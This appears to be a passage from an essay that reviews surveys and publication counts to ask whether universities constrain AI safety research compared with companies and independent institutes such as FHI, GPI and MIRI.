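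Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and the influence of existential-risk philosophy, which they say reached academia through centres such as CHAI. If they are right, a centre and its university can each change the other's research. But their data cover topics and employers, not motives, so they can't be used to test this explanation. Their point about access to data is easier to support. Companies hold the records of how people use their products, and university researchers mostly can't get them, so an academic may avoid a subject for lack of data even if the host university would welcome the work.

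The study also doesn't cover Oxford, Cambridge or any independent organisations. It is good evidence of a difference between large companies and leading American universities, but it can't be used to compare FHI with MIRI.

### Philosophy is mostly missing

Conference counts are a poor guide to the work that FHI and GPI did. The LessWrong count covers 2,328 papers accepted by three large conferences over eight years, and only two are on AI welfare. GPI, a small institute, lists nine philosophy papers on digital minds. Theoretical work on the nature of agents, which was MIRI's speciality, accounts for only 27 of the conference papers.

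This is the clearest sign in the counts that a host's discipline affects which questions its researchers study, although philosophers interested in digital minds would have applied to GPI anyway. The gap also depends on which publications are counted, since a count of philosophy journals would include almost no work on interpretability.

### Computing power

Academics commonly complain that they lack computing power, and universities have some control over this. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions that April. A typical respondent could use four GPUs, the chips that train AI models, for days at a time. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for renting computers, so most depended on whatever hardware their university had bought. When asked to rate their institution's hardware, 66% gave it three out of five or lower.

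Khandelwal and colleagues also measured how long it takes to train models on such hardware. With the best settings, four powerful A100 GPUs could train a language model with one billion parameters in 18 days and one with 6.9 billion in 170 days. An experiment comparing ten versions of a model would take about six months at the smaller size and more than four and a half years at the larger one.

Analysing an existing model takes much less computing power than training one, and 57% of respondents used their GPUs for this. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability suits universities because it does not require the largest models and produces publishable papers. But interpretability makes up a similar share of company and university papers, so a shortage of chips cannot be the main reason for its popularity.

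The survey was small, and about 60% of its respondents were doctoral students. It spread by word of mouth and social media, so it may have attracted people who were unhappy with their equipment. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) repeats its figures more than two years later. Access to computing power varies widely between universities. One respondent expected Swiss universities to share a very large new cluster, while a professor at an American liberal arts college had four GPUs in a desktop computer.

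A larger survey reached a different conclusion. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues asked more than 500 AI researchers about obstacles to their work and found that they were more concerned about talent and data than about computing power. Academics and company researchers gave similar answers. However, according to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the survey ran in June and July 2022, before ChatGPT and the enormous growth in spending that followed.

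The two surveys can both be right, because a researcher may be dissatisfied with the university's machines but consider a lack of good colleagues worse. That would fit the testimony from FHI, whose members complained much more about hiring than about chips. Averages can also hide large differences in access to hardware. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that 15 respondents had access to 85.6% of the GPUs reported, while 87.8% of participants shared less than a tenth.

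Access to models is a separate problem, because money alone cannot buy the chance to examine a company's unreleased system. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the most advanced models. But access varies within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do.

### Publication pressure

Reviewers can make a shortage of computing power worse. All three natural language processing researchers interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) said reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the best available models. One said reviewers had asked why a study did not use larger models, which an academic budget could not cover. Another had responded by looking for areas where the leading models did badly.

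Researchers in privacy and in human-computer interaction reported no such pressure. The sample is tiny, but the differences follow academic subfields, and a university could do little about them. A non-profit researcher who submitted the same paper to the same conference would face the same reviewers.

Pressure to publish also often discourages slow practical work. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who described doctoral students spending months on engineering with no clear route to a paper while their peers published three a year. The paper is not about AI safety, but a student building software to test an alignment method would face much the same choice. Even doctoral students who have more time than an FHI researcher had can find it risky to spend it on one difficult experiment.

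Fashion can now pull researchers towards AI as well as away from it. *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed software-engineering researchers and found that 58% felt pressure to link their research to generative AI or collaborate with AI researchers. Fashion may also have drawn researchers to interpretability. The academics Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, quoted in Transformer, explained its appeal: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

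Universities also make some research easier. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), based on interviews with experts on AI safety and ethics, reports that non-profits and companies often lack a formal system of ethics review, which hinders studies involving human participants. Universities have committees for this. Their paperwork may be slow, but a researcher elsewhere who wanted to measure how an AI system affects people would have to create an equivalent.

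### Career risk

The best interview evidence on career risk comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), who interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked whether AI could automate AI research and so improve itself faster and faster, one of the ideas that made FHI famous. Researchers at leading companies discussed the possibility regularly at work and said their superiors encouraged these discussions. Academics were more sceptical and had often thought about it less.

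One doctoral student said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company scientist claimed that people in universities could not talk about it without losing funding. The student's remark is better evidence because the student was describing their own surroundings and the scientist was not. Neither gave an example of someone losing a grant or a job.

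Some academics may avoid the subject because they think the idea is wrong, not because they are afraid to discuss it. One professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, and it is understandable after decades of broken promises in AI. Company staff have their own reasons to believe in rapid progress, because they see unreleased models and their employers need investors. Field and colleagues also report that "deep believers" often leave academia for the leading companies, which would widen the divide between universities and companies even if working at either changed no one's mind.

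Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through referrals and professional contacts. Krueger is also one of the main interviewees in the Transformer article, so the two sources are not fully independent.

A researcher's community may influence their choice of questions as much as their employer does. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these activities sustain a single community across companies, universities and policy organisations, with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. So two people with different employers may choose similar questions because they read the same forum and want the respect of the same colleagues.

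*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points to the AI safety community's reliance on trust and reputation, and to the risk that its members will end up thinking alike. Leaving a university would not remove the pressure to think alike and might increase it, because university employees have colleagues outside the community.

Surveys of priorities might show how much researchers in different settings really disagree, but the questions are hard to ask in a questionnaire. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) used interviews partly because some of the relevant ideas were too vague or intuitive for a conventional survey. A researcher who has adapted to an employer may also sincerely report the employer's priorities as their own.

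### What the counts miss

The largest gap in publication counts is unpublished company research. Companies can delay or stop papers, and much of their work was never meant for outsiders. In the related field of trust and safety, *Bridging Boundaries* (2025) reports that most company researchers spend their time on studies for colleagues, which lead to new features or better procedures. If companies publish their work on human feedback more readily than their work on misuse, a count will exaggerate how much they care about human feedback.

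Databases omit some published work too. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in their main database and had to collect them from the company's website. Their data also lacked the roughly 13,000 citations to one of OpenAI's best-known papers on human feedback. Including them would have raised OpenAI's citation total by nearly three quarters.

The same study found that published generative AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, especially at Google DeepMind, and suggests that the company may be keeping more of its work secret. This is plausible, but publication counts also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Over the same period, the number of papers accepted by the three conferences in the LessWrong count rose from 6,619 to 8,905. The decline may simply reflect a delay in adding recent work to the database.

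Forum posts rarely appear in these counts. Many alignment researchers publish on LessWrong and the more selective AI Alignment Forum, where they can get comments in days. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time at the current pace of AI. Krueger found that researchers outside academia also avoided conferences because they did not know how to write conference papers or already worked with everyone they wanted to reach. Counts of conference papers therefore favour universities over independent organisations.

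Joint papers create a different problem, because the institutions credited depend on the counting rule. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* is an example, though it is too old for most of these samples. Orseau, the first author, worked at Google DeepMind, while Armstrong listed both Oxford and MIRI. Counting by first author would credit the paper only to DeepMind, while counting every affiliation would also credit Oxford and MIRI.

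| Rule | Credit to Google DeepMind | Credit to Oxford |
|---|---|---|
| First author's employer, as in Delaney and colleagues' search of preprints | 1 paper | None |
| Share of authors, as in Strauss and colleagues | ½ paper | ½ paper, if the rule assigns Armstrong to Oxford |
| Any author, as in ETO's tables | 1 paper | 1 paper |

In the LessWrong count, Google DeepMind led 42 safety papers but had at least one author on 107, so the result depends heavily on whether papers led by other organisations are included. Collaboration need not change what a paper is about, though. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) examined papers from two large AI conferences between 2010 and 2023. It found that academics led most collaborations with industry and that the content of these papers did not differ significantly from that of other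 papers.

Counts by employer also don't follow researchers who move. Jan Leike worked at FHI and then at three of the leading AI companies. A database would list his later papers under the companies, along with any ideas in them that he first developed at Oxford. A paper begun at one institution often appears after its author has joined another, so publication dates can also mislead about where the work was done.

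Future publication counts will have to allow for a change at arXiv, the server where many AI researchers post papers before peer review. Boboris (2026) announced in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv was limiting each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October 2026. The server had received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, partly because AI tools make papers faster to produce. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

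The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. Five co-authors could submit ten papers a month, while a researcher working alone could submit only two. Avasthi (2026) adds that rejected submissions count towards the limit. If prolific independent researchers post more of their work on forums as a result, their preprint counts will fall even though they are producing as much as before.

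Since late 2025, an earlier arXiv rule has required computer scientists to get review articles and position papers through peer review before posting them. Some arguments about alignment are position papers, so preprint counts since then may understate conceptual work compared with experiments.

### Why different topics need not mean constraint

Suppose 100 researchers enter the field, of whom 60 want to study training methods and 40 want to study ethics. Companies hire 45 from the first group and five from the second, and universities employ the rest. Everyone then works on their preferred subject. Training methods make up 90% of the research at companies and 30% at universities, even though no employer has restricted what anyone studies.

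Publication counts cannot show whether universities hired people who already wanted to study ethics or pushed people who wanted to study training methods into it. Telling these apart would require knowing what the researchers wanted to study before they were hired. One could, for example, track people who moved between universities and companies and compare their topics with those of similar people who stayed. This would not be conclusive, because people often change employers in order to change subjects.

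The publication counts and surveys are partly consistent with the testimony. Academics have much less computing power than companies, and papers at machine learning conferences rarely address the philosophical questions that FHI and GPI studied. Concern about finding talented people is also widespread, which supports FHI's complaints about recruitment but suggests that Oxford's rules were only part of the problem.

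Academics publish a great deal of safety research, including on interpretability and alignment, and their output grew rapidly while FHI was shrinking, so the counts don't support the idea that universities as a class are hostile to such work. The freeze at Oxford stopped one institute from hiring during the field's fastest growth, and publication counts cannot show what the people it would have hired might have written.
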